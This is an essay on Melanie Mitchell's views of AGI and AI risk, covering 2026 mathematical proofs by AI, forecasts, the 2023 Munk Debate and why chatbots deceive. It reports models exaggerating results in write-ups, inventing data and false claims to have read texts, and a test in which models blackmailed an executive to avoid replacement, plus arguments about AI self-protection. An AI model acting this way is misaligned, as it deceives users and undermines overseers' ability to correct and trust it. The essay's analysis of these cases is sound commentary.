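The other side had a strong case before 2026. Hinton said in 2023 that AI systems would be "much more intelligent than us in the future". Bengio admitted that year that the models lacked some ingredients, which he called System 2, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. He thought finding them might take a few years or decades. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. Such a model is a step in the direction Bengio described, though it may not be everything he had in mind.

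Chen, Danks and their colleagues argue that AGI already exists. Johnson, writing for the University of California, mentions their case alongside a Turing test that other researchers at the San Diego campus ran in 2025. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. This is weaker evidence for AGI than it sounds, because judges who could not tell the two apart would have picked each about equally often. These judges noticed a difference but took the machine's manner for the more human one, a mistake that supports Mitchell's warning about the Eliza effect.

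Mathematics provides much better evidence. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Grids with carefully chosen spacing do somewhat better as the number of points grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. According to The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

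The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is far more famous. It concerns the function

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from a set of well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis states, every *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½. If so, the prime numbers can stray only slightly from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

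Neither result can be a memorised answer. Approximate retrieval of published techniques might explain how the models found some of the steps, but a person or a model still had to choose steps that are valid for the new problem and combine them into a working argument. Mathematicians also use known techniques, so using them shouldn't count against the models.

Shortcuts like BERT's use of word cues are no better an explanation, because a proof must set out the argument itself, and the proof checker Lean rejects it if any step fails.

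The proofs don't show how far the ability extends. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the achievement was joint, at least in its early stages. One success on a famous problem also doesn't show how often a model fails on others.

Mathematics also differs from most work in that a program such as Lean can check every step. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every million lines. A proof of 17 million lines would contain 17 mistakes on average, and the chance of its containing none would be about 1 in 24 million. With Lean, the system can find each mistake and try again until the proof passes. Someone planning a city's hospitals has no such program. An able but unreliable system should therefore do best in mathematics and programming, where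 AI has advanced fastest.

The results are consistent with jagged intelligence, but they count against an idea that Mitchell presented sympathetically in 2024. She wrote that many who study biological intelligence doubt that its "cognitive" side can exist on its own in a machine without a body. Proving theorems is almost purely cognitive work, and machines without bodies now do it at the highest level.

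### Three assessments from autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

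Epoch AI, a research group, tested something close to this in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

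These findings are compatible, because a model can save researchers much of the time they spend on programming and routine experiments without being able to replace the person who has the ideas. Epoch's result comes from a single task, but it shows a wide gap in the part of research that matters most for the AI Futures Project's forecast. It also illustrates the contamination problem Mitchell describes, since the newest models had been exposed to the method before anyone could test whether they would have invented it.

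Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Mitchell quotes on jobs, wrote "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to adapt slowly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. This is probably the closest position to Mitchell's that takes full account of the year's results.

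The main disagreement is about whether models' abilities will stay uneven. The AI Futures Project thinks it matters little that a model is bad at nursing if it is superb at AI research, because a thousand such models could work on the remaining weaknesses. Kapoor and his colleagues would reply that research is itself open-ended. Epoch's experiment supports their view for the models of mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027 or 2028 because scores on other tests have risen so quickly.

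Mitchell gives no date for AGI in The Yale Review. She writes that it is unclear whether anyone is much closer to predicting AI's future, and that she and other researchers are still struggling to design good tests. Most of the papers she listed on her website for 2026 are about such tests. Her doubts about testing ought to leave her unsure whether AGI is near or far away, because they apply to failures on benchmarks as well as to high scores. She was less careful in 2023, when she told The Hub that she did not expect AI to become capable and autonomous enough to replace every aspect of people's work "in any near future".

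### The Munk Debate

That interview was part of the preparation for a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Mitchell and LeCun opposed the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", while Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, supported it. The organisers, Munk Debates, meant a threat that could end human civilisation or damage it beyond recovery.

Bengio's main fear was that many people would gain access to AI smarter than humans, and that some would use it maliciously or foolishly. He also argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off, and therefore a reason to control its surroundings, including the people in them. Tegmark added that people could lose control even without malice or accident. He argued that companies that replace their managers with AI would outcompete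 those that don't, and that the same would happen with armies and governments, until people were no longer in control or needed.

LeCun accepted that machines would one day surpass people, but compared making them safe to making jet engines safe. Mitchell rejected more of the other side's case, saying AI systems were tools with no desires or agency of their own. She expected AI to worsen disinformation and bias, and perhaps disrupt economies, but she thought society's many layers of institutions and technologies would protect it from any sudden shock. The only scenario she found plausible was deliberate misuse, and she didn't believe AI would give people a new and uniquely powerful means of destroying humanity.

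The *New York Times* reported that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out programs, and had lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into the story and found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person was typing everything in, and had suggested using the site TaskRabbit to find a worker.

Mitchell's general arguments were weaker. Bengio's argument about self-protection requires only that a machine have a goal, not that it have desires, and its users can supply the goal. Mitchell answered Tegmark's worry about competition by saying that AI would not soon be capable enough, so this part of her case for safety does depend on AGI being far off. Her argument that society is resilient doesn't depend on that, but she gave no way to judge how large a shock society could withstand.

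Mitchell also objects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story about an AI that turns the world into paper clips because someone told it to make as many as possible. She wrote in the 2024 column that, in people, greater intelligence brings better insight into what others intend and allows them to change their behaviour accordingly. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that she argued similarly in Toronto. One reader replied under his article that a superintelligent AI might understand perfectly well what people want and not care. This is a good reply, because a confidence trickster also understands what his victims want and uses it against them.

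Von Wendt supported the motion and calls himself heavily biased. He thought Mitchell was arrogant to dismiss her opponents' fears as "ungrounded speculations", but that she and LeCun came across as quite convincing. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, also supported the motion but lists five ways the two sides talked past each other.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports that Mitchell and LeCun won by gaining 4% of the vote, but the rounded figures show a gain of three points. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The totals show only the net change, however, so more than 3% may have switched, some in each direction.

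The result is very weak evidence that Mitchell and LeCun persuaded anyone. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat.

The two sides were closer in their scientific work. Mitchell and Bengio both co-authored a 2025 paper on building "wise machines", which argues that AI needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate its own thinking.

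### A mind or a library

In September 2025 Mitchell disputed another set of stories about AI in her newsletter post *Magical Thinking on AI*, a reply to the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. Friedman had warned of an approaching superintelligence and called on the United States and China to regulate AI together. He relied heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* summarises her reply. Friedman had written that AI taught itself new languages and that chatbots pursued hidden agendas. Mitchell answered that the models' training data could explain such cases and that others had already debunked them.

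As with the CAPTCHA story, her correction undercuts one bad argument for expecting superintelligence without showing that it is unlikely. It also doesn't refute Friedman's proposal, since two governments might want common rules even for a technology with no hidden agenda. Mitchell argued for regulation led by people and based on facts.

She thinks such stories spread partly because of the words people use. She wrote about this in a *Science* column, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024). NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language* highlights her phrase "AI-as-mind" for metaphors that compare AI to a human brain or human thought, such as "neural network" and "machine learning". "Artificial intelligence" is another. John McCarthy pushed for that name in the 1950s, while his fellow founders of the field Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing".

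Some scholars prefer to describe LLMs as a cultural and social technology, like writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. These all give people access to knowledge that others have gathered, or help large numbers of people coordinate. They changed society enormously, but over a long time, and the comparison implies that LLMs will do the same rather than seize power.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes several effects of the choice of metaphor. People confide in chatbots as friends or therapists, which they would not do with a library. Scientists give chatbots IQ and personality tests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by saying that he is also allowed to read textbooks and create new knowledge, an argument that works only if the machine is like a reader.

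The effect on regulation matters most for Mitchell's view of the danger. If governments see AI as a tool, they might regulate each use of it, as they do with medical devices or car designs. If they see it as an agent that could "go rogue", they will want more aggressive measures, such as limits on the computing power companies may use to train it.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Tegmark fears rogue AI more than almost anyone, yet he told The Hub that he admired how biotechnology companies must convince a regulator that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. That is an ordinary way to regulate a product, but it would be very strict if applied to AI. The library metaphor also fits a chatbot that answers questions about history better than it fits an AI agent, which can send emails and spend its users' money.

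### Why chatbots deceive

Mitchell addresses this difficulty in her last column for *Science*, *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (2025). She describes a colleague who asked Claude to collect some data from a website and received a neatly formatted table of invented data. When he asked why, Claude apologised and admitted that it had made up "fictional participant data", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's extract of the column. Similarly, a writer sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which she should submit to an agent. It praised them all, assured her that it had read every word, and quoted lines that were not in any of them.

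Mitchell's most alarming example comes from Anthropic's tests. The testers told a model that it was "Alex", an AI employed by an imaginary company to read and send email, and that its goal was to make American industry more competitive. The model then found messages showing that the chief executive planned to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and others showing that he was having an affair. The testers tried this and related scenarios on several reasoning models. Mitchell reports that in nearly all the tests, the model threatened the chief executive in some way. One model told him it had information that could seriously harm the company and people in it.

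Mitchell thinks that two features of training explain the model's behaviour more simply than a fear of being shut down does. A model that has learned to continue human writing is good at playing whatever character the prompt describes. Anthropic, for example, advises customers that Claude will analyse a company's accounts better if they first tell it that it is a chief financial officer. A prompt about an AI under threat resembles many science-fiction stories, and the model continues the plot. Anthropic's testers acknowledged that they had put a lot of suggestive information close together. The model may have used the affair because a detail like that usually matters later in a story.

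The other feature is training on human preferences. People tend to choose polite, encouraging answers that agree with their views, so a model trained on those choices learns to flatter. It may also learn to invent a result rather than disappoint the user by admitting that it couldn't do the task.

This account explains the invented data and the praise well. It is also a plausible explanation of the blackmail, but Mitchell doesn't test it in the column. Following her principles, one could remove the dramatic cues one at a time and see when the threats stop, but she cites no such experiment. The explanation also has little bearing on the danger, because an AI agent with access to a company's email could send the victim the same threat whether it was playing a part or actually afraid.

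Mitchell accepts this. She notes that blackmail and resistance to shutdown had so far appeared only in tests. But she warns that companies were moving towards agents that act on their own in the real world, where such behaviour could do harm and hackers could exploit it. References invented by AI had already turned up in court rulings, news reports and a White House report. She is among the researchers who think that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, and that people must always be able to supervise and control these systems. In 2023 she had been very optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI, but two years later she thought that such a limit would probably conflict with most AI companies' commercial interests and with American politics.

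Mitchell still disagreed with Bengio, who fears machines that pursue their goals more intelligently than people can. She fears that companies will give power to machines that do not understand what they are doing. That danger doesn't depend on AGI being close, and the machines' lack of humanlike understanding makes it worse.
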